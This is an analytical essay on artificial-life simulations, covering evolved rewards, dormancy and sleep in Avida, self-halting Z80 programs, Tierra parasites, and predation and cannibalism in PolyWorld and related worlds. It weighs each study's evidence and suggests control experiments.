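Learning algorithms usually give later rewards less weight, so these rewards favour becoming happy early and staying that way. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a rise of 10 followed by a fall of 10 one step later adds up to 1, but if the fall comes ten steps later, the total is about 6.5. Without this weighting, the rewards over a life would add up to the animal's last happiness minus its first, and happiness in between would make no difference.

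Strannegård and colleagues report three studies in which they say natural phenomena "emerge in the models without being hardwired". In all three, the policy networks had some training before the animals began to reproduce.

The first study simulates grass, deer and wolves. A deer's happiness depends on its energy and the smell of wolves, and a wolf's on its energy and the smell of deer. In both of the study's simulations, the populations rose and fell in turn, first grass, then deer, then wolves. The Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of predators and prey, produce the same pattern without representing individual animals or learning. Such cycles require only that predators multiply when prey is plentiful and starve when it is not, so we can infer little from them about what the deer and wolves learned.

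The second study is about copepods, which are small crustaceans. In nature, they often rise to the surface at night to feed and sink by day into darker water, where predators that hunt by sight find them less easily. Biologists call this diel vertical migration. The simulated sea had day and night, light that faded with depth, phytoplankton for the copepods to eat and krill that ate the copepods. The researchers ran the simulation after a million steps of training and saw a clear daily migration.

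They made the copepods' happiness depend on energy and light intensity, but did not program a timetable or an instruction to sink at dawn. They do not give the formula or say whether light raises or lowers happiness. If light lowers happiness, which would fit the result, the migration follows almost directly. By day, the bright water near the surface would make a copepod unhappy, so it would learn to go down. At night, the surface is dark too and only energy would matter, so it would learn to go up to the food. Evolution cannot have produced this preference for darkness, because the copepods were already learning from it before any of them reproduced.

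The copepods' behaviour resembles that of the wall-following robot, which fails the emergence test. Someone who knows the two parts of the copepod's happiness and where the food is can predict roughly what it will do. The copepods learned the movement and nobody scripted it, but the designers seem to have put the avoidance of light straight into the reward. In nature, the danger from predators is a reason to avoid the light.

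An experiment could separate the two explanations by removing light from the happiness network, keeping the krill hunting by sight, and checking whether the copepods still sink by day. If they did, predation or the search for food would be causing the migration; if they stopped, the cause would be the supplied preference.

Strannegård and colleagues also report that the copepods fled from predators and avoided their smell. The escapes are plausible, because a copepod could feel when it was touching krill. It is harder to understand how the copepods avoided a smell, since the paper does not list smell among their senses.

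The third study is the most convincing because it includes a gene that does nothing. Goats live among green grass, which is good for them; yellow grass, which is bad but not deadly; and red grass, which kills them. They can inherit a reflex against eating any one of the three colours, and a "blue" gene has no effect on reflexes.

The gene against red grass came to dominate the population. The gene against yellow grass did no better than the blue gene, apparently because goats could learn to avoid yellow grass. The gene against green grass kept goats from good food, and goats with this gene repeatedly died out and reappeared by mutation.

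A goat that eats red grass dies before it can learn from the mistake. Reward can teach a creature only about things it survives at least once, and for the rest it depends on what it inherits. In the goat study, the researchers supplied all the reflexes, so evolution invented no behaviour and only determined which reflexes were worth having.

### Rewards that evolve

Hand-written happiness does not explain where such preferences come from. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) addresses that question with a design much like the two weights in the sweetness example. Prey and predators inherit weights that turn what they eat, do and sense into a reward, and during life they learn to get as much of it as they can. The simulation does not use a score to choose parents. An agent dies when its energy falls below zero, and may also die at any time with a probability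 that depends on its age and energy.

The designers decide which quantities can enter the reward, and evolution sets the weight of each one, positive or negative. A negative weight on sensing a predator would work as fear, and a positive weight on sensing one's own kind would work as a social reward. Such fear could more fairly be called unprogrammed than the copepods' response to light, because the designers would have made it possible without deciding that predators should be unpleasant.

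It is also easier to read than an evaluation network, because each weight is one number whose average a researcher can follow through the generations. But a weight's effect depends on the other weights and on the surroundings. In the sweetness example, a creature with a small weight on energy and one with a large weight both eat berries until the new fruit arrives.

Evolution may also make reward less important. A reward reduces everything that happens to a creature to one number, which limits how efficiently the creature can learn. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that mutations sometimes let other information leak into the learning process. Most leaks would presumably do harm, but selection would keep the helpful ones, and after enough of them the species would rely much less on explicit reward.

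This is a hypothesis about how efficient learning evolves, which the paper aims to demonstrate in evolving neural networks. If it is right, the reward becomes a poorer guide to behaviour as evolution goes on. A creature might still inherit a reward for sweetness but learn much of what it knows about food from other signals that selection has built into the way it learns.

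## Dormancy when food is scarce

A creature that starves in its first winter cannot learn from the experience. One way to survive winter is dormancy, a state of low activity and energy use that a creature enters when food is scarce. Hibernation is a seasonal form of dormancy.

### When dormancy pays

Suppose a creature starts the winter with 100 units of energy. If it stays awake, it uses 1.5 units a day more than it finds. If it goes dormant, it uses only 0.2 units a day, but has a 0.5% chance each day of being killed by a predator. For simplicity, assume that an awake creature always escapes.

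The awake creature starves on day 67, because 100 ÷ 1.5 is about 66.7, so it cannot survive a 90-day winter. A creature that is dormant throughout uses only 18 units in that time, and its chance of escaping predators for all 90 days is

0.995^90 ≈ 0.64

In a 60-day winter, the awake creature reaches spring with 10 units left. The table also includes a creature that stays awake for 60 days and then goes dormant if winter hasn't ended.

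| Behaviour | 60-day winter | 90-day winter |
|---|---|---|
| Awake throughout | survives, 10 units left | starves on day 67 |
| Dormant throughout | 74% survive, 88 units left | 64% survive, 82 units left |
| Awake for 60 days, then dormant | survives, 10 units left | 86% survive, 4 units left |

Dormancy may therefore be the worse strategy in the shorter winter, when a quarter of the dormant creatures die and all the awake ones survive. The outcome depends on how much a larger reserve in spring increases the number of offspring. Staying awake is better if all survivors leave the same number, but dormancy is better if a creature with 88 units in reserve leaves at least 1.35 times as many offspring as one with 10.

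A creature that goes dormant late has the best chance of surviving the 90-day winter, but it emerges with almost no stored energy. Selection could favour an early or a late start, depending on how much leftover energy helps in spring and whether anything in the surroundings indicates how much winter is left.

The budget also assumes that there is very little food to find. If searching harder cut the awake creature's net loss from 1.5 units a day to 1.1, it would last the full 90 days without dormancy. So scarcity can also favour more activity, and in some experiments it has. For example, *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* tested evolved foragers in small worlds with many or few resources, and measured how often an agent ate while it had food in view. Some agents behaved the same in both worlds, while others were greedier where resources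 were low.

Acerbi, McNamara and Nunn (2008), in *To sleep or not to sleep*, gave each simulated animal 24 genes, one for each hour of the day, which determined when it looked for food and when it slept. A genetic algorithm then evolved these timetables. According to the results quoted in the blog post *Do androids dream of electric sheep?* (2008), the animals slept less when food patches ran out faster and more when there were more food patches, which is the opposite of dormancy. In this model, the animals had to get sleep at particular sites, much as they did food, and they spent more time on whichever was rarer. A simulated creature that sleeps is therefore not necessarily saving energy.

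### Sleep in Avida

In the Avida sleep experiment, Beckmann and colleagues made food disappear completely for part of each day, so searching for it then was useless. The population lived on a 60-by-60 grid with room for 3,600 organisms. A day lasted 256 time steps, and an organism ran one instruction per step on average. Food appeared at the start of each day, and while it was present, an organism that completed any of five logic tasks received the full energy reward. After it disappeared, the same tasks earned nothing.

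The organisms could not use up the resource, however many of them completed tasks, so shortages resulted only from timing, not from competition.

Beckmann and colleagues divided the simulation into "years" of 500 identical days, so a year had no seasons. The resource was available all day in the first year, and at the start of each later year they shortened its daily availability by 16 time steps, or 6.25% of a full day. After 16 cuts the resource was gone for good, and the population could only use up its stored energy and die.

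Besides the instructions "sense" and "time", the researchers supplied four versions of "sleep". Each uses a hundredth of the energy of an ordinary instruction, and they last 10, 20, 40 and 80 times as long.

One evolved organism combined these with existing instructions into a loop of five:

1. "H-search" marks the position of the next instruction.
2. "Sleep" puts the organism to sleep for a while.
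3. "Sense" reads the amount of resource when the organism wakes.
4. "If-equ-0" checks whether that amount is zero. If it is not, the organism skips the next instruction.
5. "Mov-head" sends the organism back to the marked position, where it goes to sleep again.

The organism repeats steps 2 to 5 as long as there is no resource. When the resource returns, it skips step 5 and continues with the rest of its genome. A human programmer would probably have put "sense" before "sleep". Because the evolved code puts "sleep" first, the organism sleeps at least once whenever it reaches this code, even during the day.

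Beckmann and colleagues report that the adaptive behaviour arose in 37 of 50 runs. They do not say how strong the daily rhythm had to be for a run to count. They illustrate the behaviour with one population on a day when the resource was available for the first 112 time steps.

| Time step | Resource | Organisms asleep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | available | 231 |
| 64 | available | 108 |
| 128 | gone | 469 |
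| 152 | gone | 1,355 |
| 180 | gone | 2,111 |
| 204 | gone | 1,502 |
| 228 | gone | 667 |
| 256 | about to return | 189 |

At the peak, 2,111 of the 3,600 organisms were asleep, or 58.6%. This was far above the average daily peak across all 50 runs, which was just over 10%. Even if the 13 runs without the behaviour had no sleepers, the other 37 would have averaged only about 14%. The 50-run average was still significantly higher than in 50 comparison runs where the resource never went away, so the shortage clearly had an effect. In most populations, however, the majority of organisms stayed awake through it.

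Some organisms appeared to anticipate when the resource would vanish and return. Beckmann and colleagues examined genomes from a population that had the resource for half of each day. These organisms started to sleep just before the resource vanished and began preparing data for their tasks just before it came back. Both habits help, because an organism earns nothing for a task it finishes after the resource vanishes, and preparing early lets it finish more tasks in time.

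The table shows much more clearly that organisms woke before the resource returned than that they fell asleep before it disappeared. The number asleep fell by about 90% between step 180 and the end of the day, before there was any resource to sense. But 16 steps after the resource had gone, only 469 organisms were asleep, and the number peaked 52 steps after that.

The five-instruction loop cannot explain the early rising, because an organism in that loop goes back to sleep until it senses the resource. An early riser needs a way to measure time. It might use the supplied "time" instruction, or run a series of sleeps that together last slightly less than the night. The published code does not show which of these evolved.

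### Selection against sleeping

Since sleeping used so little energy, it is odd that more organisms didn't do it. To find out why, Beckmann and colleagues repeated the runs with a shrinking resource, but replaced all four sleep instructions with one called "nop-x", which does nothing, takes one processor cycle and uses the ordinary amount of energy.

The useless instruction nop-x was significantly more common than the sleep instructions, both in the genomes and among the instructions that organisms ran. If sleep instructions had been no more harmful than nop-x, random mutation should have made them about equally common, so selection had been removing sleep. Organisms that wasted a single cycle at the full rate of energy use did better than organisms that slept for many cycles at a hundredth of that rate.

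The likely reason is that Avida organisms compete for space as well as energy. A dormant organism is no more likely to be replaced than its neighbours, but it loses time in which it could have copied itself. In the winter budget, the disadvantage of dormancy came from a predator.

Selection could work against sleep and still produce sleepers because most sleep instructions that mutation inserts will send an organism to sleep at the wrong time of day. Selection can remove those and keep the few that run at night. The instruction counts are consistent with this. In the first half of the runs, organisms carried many more sleep instructions than they executed. As the resource dwindled, the gap narrowed until organisms were executing nearly all the sleep instructions they had. They also used the longer sleeps more. The number of sleep instructions in the genome did not grow to match the extra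 sleeping, so evolution seems to have changed when and how organisms used them rather than how many they carried.

The control shows that sleep instructions were harmful on the whole, but it does not measure how much an organism gained from sleeping at night. One could measure this by replacing an evolved sleeper's sleep instructions with nop-x and letting the altered and original versions compete in the same world.

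Time lost to dormancy should matter less in an emptier world. In separate Avida experiments, described in his doctoral dissertation *Evolving Cooperative, Energy-Conserving, Agent-Based Systems*, Beckmann (2010) varied how fast resources flowed in. When resources were plentiful, the grid filled up and organisms evolved to reproduce after roughly 300 instructions. When resources were very scarce, much of the grid stayed empty and organisms took close to 2,000 instructions, the longest life the settings allowed. Beckmann explains that when empty cells are available, newborns do not have to replace existing organisms, so organisms can live longer and collect more energy before dividing.

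This is a slower life rather than dormancy, but it suggests that a creature loses little by pausing when a shortage has already thinned out the population. In the sleep experiment, the population stayed at full size while the nights grew longer. A world where many creatures die each winter might select for dormancy more strongly, though this is a guess that goes beyond the published results.

The sleep experiment is still the best-documented case of dormancy in an artificial ecosystem. It concerns a daily cycle, as does the migration of Ecotwin's copepods. The experimenters also built in the act of sleeping.

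### The search for a winter

It is hard to find a controlled experiment in which creatures evolved to lie dormant through a winter. This is slightly surprising, because dormancy has evolved independently many times in nature, as *A game of life with dormancy* (2024) points out.

Dormancy through a season is probably harder to evolve than dormancy through a night. A creature that lives for several days meets several nights, and the same rule helps it each time. A creature that lives for less than a year meets one winter at most, and many generations may pass without meeting any. In that time, selection would tend to remove a dormancy trait that lowers fitness. The creature also needs a cue that works over months, because by the time food runs out it may be too late to prepare.

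Mirolli and Parisi (2003), in *Artificial Organisms that Sleep*, studied which cues simulated organisms use to time their sleep, though only for day and night. The organisms used more energy being active at night than they gained from food, and they evolved to be active by day and sleep after dark. The researchers then moved the population to a world with caves, which are dark even at noon, so an organism that relies on light alone may stay asleep when it should go out and feed. Mirolli and Parisi let the organisms evolve a light sensor, an internal clock or both. The best solution was a light sensor that adjusted the clock.

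They suggest that the same arrangement may help organisms adapt to seasonal changes in day length. That seems plausible, because a clock that light can correct could follow the days as they shorten without being disrupted much by one cave or one dark afternoon. But following day length falls short of staying dormant until spring, and their experiment had no seasons.

The Avida work stopped at a similar point. In 2007, Beckmann and colleagues wrote that seasonal models were under development. Three years later, Beckmann still listed them as future work, but by then he had a design. The organisms would start near the equator of a simulated sphere, where the resource hardly varies, and their descendants would spread north into places where it varied more and more. This would spare the first generations a full winter and let a response evolve gradually. Later chapters of the dissertation cover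 other ways to save energy, including groups of organisms that stop copying themselves when the group becomes crowded.

Several recent simulations do have seasons or a sleep action, but what they test is different:

- The learning agents in *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) live through alternating summers and winters on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. All growing plants die when winter begins and only seeds remain. The behaviour that the paper reports is agriculture. If anything in this world is dormant it is the seeds, and the designers wrote their survival into the rules.
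- *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) evolves agents in worlds with one to four "seasons". A change of season changes which colours of food are edible and which are poisonous. An agent has to change its diet, but no season is a winter in the sense of a time without food.
- The agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) can sleep, but only when their energy is below half its maximum. Sleep then restores it. Their reward at each step is 0.5 when health, food, drink and energy are all above half, and 0.3 when energy alone is below. An agent that sleeps off its tiredness therefore gets more reward, and does so whether food is scarce or plentiful.

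*A game of life with dormancy* adds spores to Conway's Game of Life, with a setting for how well they survive. Researchers can use the model to study how dormancy affects a population in a very simple world. But because the spores are built into the rules, the model cannot show how dormancy might evolve in creatures that began without it.

The closest thing to a report of seasonal dormancy is *Life Simulation*, a hobbyist's development log for a home-made world of creatures with neural networks. The hobbyist, Boss Hi, added seasons that changed how much food appeared. Over time, the creatures seemed to stop moving around in winter, though Boss Hi did not know how that had happened.

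This anecdote is untested, and the same log entry contains a more mundane explanation. The creatures stayed still and reproduced, and their young were born with a full supply of food even when the parent was starving. A lineage could therefore survive the winter by reproducing, while moving would only waste energy. If that is what happened, the creatures were living on food that the birth rule created rather than conserving a reserve.

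The creatures may instead have stopped because they had reached a neighbour, since the author had added seasons and, at the same time, a neuron that drew creatures towards one another. Or the creatures that moved a lot may have died when winter came, leaving mostly inactive ones on the screen, in which case no individual needs to have changed its behaviour with the season. The author also described the population counter as "very faulty" at the time, but reported in a later entry that it was fixed.

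A few simple changes to the experiment would resolve this. The author could make each parent supply its child's food from its own energy, remove the grouping neuron, and record how far the same creatures move in summer and in winter. If they still slowed down each winter and sped up in spring, that would be fairly good evidence of dormancy. It would also go further than the Avida result in one respect, because this simulation apparently had no sleep action, so the creatures would have had to save energy by not moving.

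### Programs that stop when running is expensive

A recent experiment without seasons or food helps separate two parts of dormancy, saving energy and responding to a cue. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) start with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, written in the machine code of the Z80, an early microprocessor. When two programs meet, the computer joins them end to end and runs the result. The experimenters supply no self-copying program, but some random programs happen to copy themselves over their partners, and these soon take over.

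Before a meeting, each program takes a test. The computer puts a number between 0 and 15 into one of the processor's storage slots, register D, and runs the program for up to 512 instructions. It then checks whether the program has worked out a particular formula, such as the square of the number. A program that fails has a 30% chance of going on to the meeting. A program that gets three answers right has a better chance, but has to pay for its running time:

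chance of meeting = 1 − C × (instructions used ÷ 512)

C is the energy penalty, which Cicala and colleagues varied from 0 to 0.7. With C at 0.3, a correct program that runs until the limit has a 70% chance, while one that stops after 64 instructions has about a 96% chance. With C at 0.7, a correct program that runs until the limit has a 30% chance, the same as a program that fails the test.

The Z80 has a "halt" instruction, so programs could stop themselves from the start. As the penalty rose, programs more often halted as soon as they had the answer, so they ran for fewer instructions. Over 800 runs, 100 at each of eight penalty levels, the rank correlation between the penalty and the average running time was −0.61, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no consistent trend. The penalty did not change how often solutions to the tasks evolved.

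The same code runs in the test and in the meeting, so a program that always halts before it reaches its copying instructions will do well in the test but leave no offspring. Some programs avoided this by checking register D, halting if it was above zero and otherwise going on to copy themselves. D always starts at zero in a meeting, but during the test it holds the input, which is above zero 15 times out of 16.

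To count such cases, Cicala and colleagues took programs that gave a correct answer and ran each one twice, changing only the value in D. Conditional halting became more common as the penalty rose (the correlation was only 0.21), but it remained a minority strategy even at high penalties. The method would miss about one conditional halter in sixteen, because the two runs were identical when the test input was zero.

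The designers supplied the halt instruction, the penalty and the number in D, but they did not intend programs to use that number to distinguish a test from a meeting. This use therefore belongs to the third degree of unprogrammed behaviour. The number is a cue rather than a signal because it gives programs information but did not evolve to do so.

Conditional halting resembles dormancy because a program becomes inactive when a cue is present and activity is disadvantageous. However, no resource is running short, and halting does not preserve the program for better conditions later. Some lineages used the same cue to skip the start of their copying routine during the test, which is closer to digital organisms that stopped replicating under test than to hibernation.

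## Predation and parasitism

Predators and parasites take resources from other creatures, whereas a dormant creature survives a shortage on its own reserves. A predator kills and eats its prey, while a parasite exploits a host, usually without killing it.

Simulations differ widely in how much predatory or parasitic behaviour their designers built in. Thomas Ray's Tierra had no action for attacking or feeding. PolyWorld had one action for fighting and another for eating, and the agents in Bejjani and colleagues' simulation could kill with a single action. In other simulations, the designers decided in advance which creatures were predators.

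### How a Tierra parasite copies itself

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which could only copy itself. Each program, or creature, has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns to run. Once creatures fill 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper begins to kill them. Creatures move closer to the front of the reaper's queue as they age and when they make errors.

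A program in Tierra jumps to another piece of code by giving a short pattern of 0s and 1s instead of a numbered address. The system then searches the surrounding memory for the nearest complementary pattern, with the 0s and 1s swapped. The ancestor has the label 1111 at its beginning, 1110 at its end and 1100 at its copying routine. It finds its two ends, subtracts one position from the other to get its length, reserves that much memory and calls the copying routine.

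No creature can write in another's memory, but it can read and run the code there. With these rules, one mutation is enough to produce a parasite:

1. A single bit flips in the label of the copying routine. The label changes from 1100 to 1110, which normally marks the end of the program.
2. The mutant measures itself, stops at the wrong label and gets a length of 45 instead of 80.
3. It reserves space for 45 instructions and copies only that many. Its own copying routine has lost its label, so it presumably runs a neighbour's.
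4. The daughter has no copying routine, but it still has the code that measures its length and calls for 1100.
5. The system searches for that label. If a normal creature lies within the search limit, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the daughter's processor jumps into that creature's copying routine.
6. The routine copies whichever program the processor's registers point to. They hold the daughter's position and length, so the host's code produces another parasite.

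This mutation is not especially rare. Ray's settings flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. The ancestor has 80 instructions of five bits each, so copying changes any particular bit about once in 5,000 to 12,500 births. Each birth takes roughly 800 executed instructions, so the change happens about once in every 4 to 10 million executed instructions. Random flips in living creatures make it happen sooner, and Ray found that parasites typically began to appear within the first few million instructions.

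A parasite is 35 instructions shorter than the ancestor, whose copying loop runs ten instructions for every one it copies, so a parasite saves about 350 steps per birth. This saving matters most when every creature gets the same amount of processor time. Ray could set the system to favour small creatures, large ones or neither, but he studied the ecology in detail only in worlds that favoured small ones, so the parasites owed some of their success to that setting.

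"Parasite" is also a slightly strong word for these creatures. The host loses no memory or processor time when another creature runs its code, and is harmed only by having a faster competitor for space. The host can also be dead, because the reaper frees a dead creature's memory without erasing the code. Ray suspected that parasites sometimes mixed up living, dead and half-copied code. This would explain why they scrambled genomes enough for populations to keep evolving after he turned mutation off.

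Ray made parasitism possible by letting creatures run one another's code and letting searches cross the boundary between them. He acknowledged that the operating system and the instruction set determine which relationships are possible. But he wrote no parasite and no instruction for exploiting a neighbour, so these parasites belong to the third degree of unprogrammed behaviour, in which a supplied part is put to a new use.

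### Resistance and what followed

When one kind of creature lives off another, an improvement in either changes what selection favours in the other. Biologists call the resulting series of adaptations an arms race. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes one that took about a billion executed instructions.

| Creature | Length | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
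| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a host's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own routine and resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| Later parasite | 51 | Gets past the resistance |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copies itself, and takes over the processors of parasites |
| Social creature | 61 | Needs a similar creature next to it |
| Cheater | 27 | Takes over execution as it passes between social creatures |

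To test resistance, Ray put a parasite between two hosts and let them reproduce. When the host was the ancestor, the two populations coexisted indefinitely in a stable cycle. When the host was a resistant one of 79 instructions, the parasites reproduced for a while and then disappeared. One of the 51-instruction parasites, however, was able to coexist with the same resistant host.

This parasite descended directly from the 45-instruction one, with seven new instructions replacing an old one. Ray tested fourteen other parasites of the same length and none could invade, so the extra length alone does not explain how this one got past the resistance. Ray did not work out how the resistance operated or what the seven new instructions did to overcome it.

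I put more weight on these tests than on the order in which the creatures appeared, because one kind can replace another for reasons unrelated to parasitism. Ray paired stored genomes, so he could change the host while keeping the parasite the same, or the reverse. He does not report how many times he repeated each pairing.

Hyper-parasites not only resisted parasites but also took over their processors. After a parasite's processor runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, it continues into the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop instead of returning to the parasite's code. The loop measures the hyper-parasite and puts its position and length into the registers, so the processor makes hyper-parasites from then on. The hyper-parasite that Ray analysed differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions.

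The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. Soon social creatures appeared, which could not reproduce alone. To start measuring itself, a social creature jumps to a label at its end instead of its beginning. If a similar creature lies just before it in memory, the jump lands in that neighbour's tail, and execution continues from there into the social creature's own beginning. Ray thought selection favoured this method because it allowed shorter genomes, partly by letting creatures use labels of three instructions instead of four.

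This arrangement could be exploited because execution had to pass from one creature to the next. A cheater of only 27 instructions could sit between two of them and capture the processor as it passed.

The terms "social" and "cheater" overstate what these programs do, which is pass a processor around. Ray, who trained as an ecologist, admitted that he had found the ecological patterns he already knew, and wrote that "what we see is what we know". The names matter less here than they might elsewhere because he traced the path of execution through the code, so readers can follow what the cheater's 27 instructions do without accepting the name.

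Parasites also affected which hosts survived. Ray started a community with hosts of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest kinds remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same starting community, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite. Ecologists see a similar effect in nature, where a predator or parasite can stop the best competitors from crowding out the rest. Ray's result comes from a single comparison that was not repeated.

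### Fighting and eating in PolyWorld

Predation was part of PolyWorld's design from the beginning. Yaeger describes the rules that make it possible in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*. A creature fights by overlapping another and activating its fight neuron above a threshold. It eats by overlapping a piece of food and activating its eating neuron.

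Every creature has two stores of energy. Eating fills both, and activity drains them. An attack drains only one, called health energy, and the victim dies when it reaches zero. Its body then becomes food containing whatever energy is left in the other store.

This division makes killing for food worthwhile. With a single store, an attacker would have to drain its victim completely to kill it, and the carcass would contain no food. Yaeger therefore gave creatures both the ability to fight and a meal at the end of a fight, and left evolution to determine when they fought, which creatures they attacked and whether they ate the remains.

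The damage depends on the attacker:

damage = attack factor × activation of the fight neuron × health energy × strength × size advantage

The attack factor is the same for the whole world, but a creature's genes set its strength and size. Strength multiplies all the energy that a creature spends, including what it uses for thinking and moving. A large creature can store more energy and do more damage, but it uses more energy to move. Selection could therefore favour small, weak creatures where fights are rare.

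Behaviour mattered less in John Holland's ECHO, another simulated world of that period, because its creatures had genes for "offence" and "defence" that decided the outcome of an encounter. In PolyWorld, genes affect a fight through the creature's body and neural network, and a strong creature may never attack.

Yaeger named several ways of life that kept recurring. "Frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat or mate, and met enough food and partners by chance. "Edge runners" circled the border of the world. Enough of them died along the way that the others could live partly on their carcasses without killing anything.

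The "dervishes" evolved in a world where falling off the edge was fatal. They turned rapidly, which kept them away from the edge, and their readiness to fight varied from place to place. Waves of more and less aggressive behaviour spread through the population. Yaeger could see how strongly creatures were activating their fight neurons, because this turned their bodies redder. He thought the pattern suggested tit for tat, a strategy of treating others as they have treated you. The waves are weak evidence for this, since neighbours may have behaved alike simply because they were related.

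In some of the more varied PolyWorld simulations, creatures sped up or fought back when attacked. Yaeger saw both responses in more than one simulation. However, a creature's network receives only what it sees, its level of health energy and a random number. The creature has no sense that registers an attack, so these responses are not good examples of evolved defence.

A creature that speeds up when its health energy is low would seem to flee from an attacker, but it would also speed up when it was hungry. A creature that speeds up at the sight of any neighbour would also seem to flee, and Yaeger did observe creatures that sped up in response to what they saw. Real fleeing is possible too, because a victim can see its attacker's red colour. Yaeger had not yet analysed the networks, so it is not clear from his observations which explanation is correct.

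### The indolent cannibals

The best-known PolyWorld strain, whose members Yaeger called "indolent cannibals", hardly moved. They stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with one another, fought, killed one another and ate the dead. Yaeger reports only that the creatures ate each other, though retellings often say that parents produced young in order to eat them. The victims probably included offspring because the creatures lived so close together, but Yaeger gives no figures for who ate whom.

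The strain was most common in early simulations, when parents did not have to provide their offspring's energy. Newborns started with energy that no creature had gathered, and a creature that ate a newborn gained that energy. Yaeger later required each parent to give its child a fraction of its remaining energy, determined by a gene, and the two contributions together became the child's starting energy.

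Some invented numbers show the difference this makes. Suppose a newborn has 100 units of energy, mating costs its parents 10 units between them, and killing and eating it costs another 10. If it dies before using or gathering any energy, the parents' account looks like this:

| | Free newborns | Parents pay |
|---|---|---|
| Energy given to the child | 0 | −100 |
| Mating | −10 | −10 |
| Killing and eating | −10 | −10 |
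| Energy from the carcass | +100 | +100 |
| Balance | +80 | −20 |

The old rule let a family live without finding any food. Under the new rule, the family loses energy with every round and gains from eating a child only if the child has first gathered enough food to cover the loss. The strain became much rarer after the change, but its numbers still rose occasionally near the corners of the world, where creatures with poor control of their movements got stuck together.

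Energy may also have leaked into the world through carcasses. Yaeger's program could set a minimum amount of food for every carcass, regardless of how much energy the creature had left. If the minimum were 30 units and a creature died with 10, its death would create 20 units from nothing. Yaeger does not say what minimum these runs used. PolyWorld did graph the difference between the energy entering the world as food and the energy leaving it, which should settle near zero if the two balance.

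Yaeger next stopped dead creatures from turning into food, and the same sort of strain emerged even without the free meals. He concluded that the main advantage of staying in a crowd was that mates were always available.

I think Yaeger was right that food from carcasses was not essential, but the strain could still have benefited if births took no energy from the parents, even when nobody ate the newborns. Under that rule, a lineage can keep going by producing one well-fed generation after another. The hobbyist's creatures that stopped moving in winter may have survived as a lineage in the same way. Yaeger does not state whether parents were losing energy to their offspring when he removed the carcasses, so it is hard to separate the benefit of nearby mates from the benefit of the birth rule.

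The flare-ups in the corners are better evidence for the importance of mates, because they continued after Yaeger closed the main source of free energy. Either way, nobody intended the creatures to sit in a heap and eat one another. The case resembles specification gaming, except that the strain exploited a rule of the world rather than a score.

### Killing in larger worlds

Bejjani and colleagues supplied a much more powerful attack than PolyWorld's. At full strength, it kills every agent in the three-by-three square in front of the attacker. Victims drop their resources where they die, so the attacker has to move there and eat to benefit directly.

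Bejjani and colleagues compared sighted and blind agents on the Ocean map, with four runs for each combination of sight and world size. Both groups had a compass and could sense the resources in their own cell. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the four runs.

| World size (cells) | Sighted: share of actions spent attacking | Sighted: kills per attack | Blind: share of actions spent attacking | Blind: kills per attack |
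|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1.1–1.6% | 0.71–0.78 | 5.4–7.6% | 0.20–0.30 |
| 512 × 512 | 1.5% | 0.73–0.78 | 4.2–4.8% | 0.24–0.46 |
| 256 × 256 | 1.3–1.4% | 0.75–0.78 | 0.5–3.3% | 0.38–1.07 |
| 128 × 128 | 1.0–1.2% | 0.77–0.79 | 0.6–56.2% | 0.56–1.03 |

The 56.2% comes from a population that died out, and its attack rate rose sharply as the number of agents fell. The other three blind populations in the smallest world attacked between 0.6% and 1.6% of the time, similar to the sighted ones.

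In the two larger worlds, sighted agents clearly attacked less often than blind ones and killed more agents per attack. Bejjani and colleagues describe a kill rate of about 75% and suggest that specialised predation had emerged. This rate is the average number of kills per attack, not the share of attacks that succeed. One attack can kill several agents, which is how some blind populations averaged more than one kill per attack. A rate of 75% could mean that one attack in four kills three agents and the other three miss.

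Crowding also complicates the comparison. On the 512 × 512 grid, the sighted populations averaged about 16,300 agents in 262,144 cells. If their positions were random, a square of nine cells would contain 0.56 agents on average, so an agent attacking at random moments would kill about 0.56 others per attack. The blind populations averaged about 7,300 agents, so the equivalent figure is 0.25. Sighted agents actually killed 0.75 others per attack and blind agents 0.38, about 1.3 and 1.5 times the rates expected by chance.

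By this rough estimate, crowding could account for the whole difference in kills per attack between the two groups on that grid. However, Bejjani and colleagues saw blind agents gather in clusters, where a random attack is more likely to hit another agent, but sighted agents almost never did. They name the clusters as a confounding factor and suggest that sighted agents may have learned to avoid one another over the generations. If so, a random attack by a sighted agent would average fewer than 0.56 kills, and sighted agents would aim better than my estimate implies.

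Avoidance might be an evolved defence against attack, or it might just be a good way to forage, since two agents in the same place compete for the same food. All the Ocean populations could attack, so comparing sighted and blind agents cannot separate these explanations. If sighted agents crowded together again in a run with the attack action switched off, that would point to defence.

### Did the killers eat their victims?

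Bejjani and colleagues count attacks, kills and how often agents eat, but they do not report whether attackers eat what their victims drop, so the central part of predation remains unconfirmed. Sighted agents spent more than half their actions eating, but most of what they ate could have been food that was already lying around.

Selection can favour killing even when the killer doesn't eat its victim. Killing a neighbour removes a competitor for the world's limited biomass, and the biomass the victim drops may go to another agent. That agent could easily be a relative of the killer, because children appear directly behind their parents.

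Another experiment by Bejjani and colleagues shows that the strength of the attack matters, though it does not settle this point. A full-strength attack removes 10 health points, the most an agent can have, and the researchers also tried attacks that removed 5 or 2.5. They ran each strength four times, using sighted agents on the 256 × 256 Ocean map.

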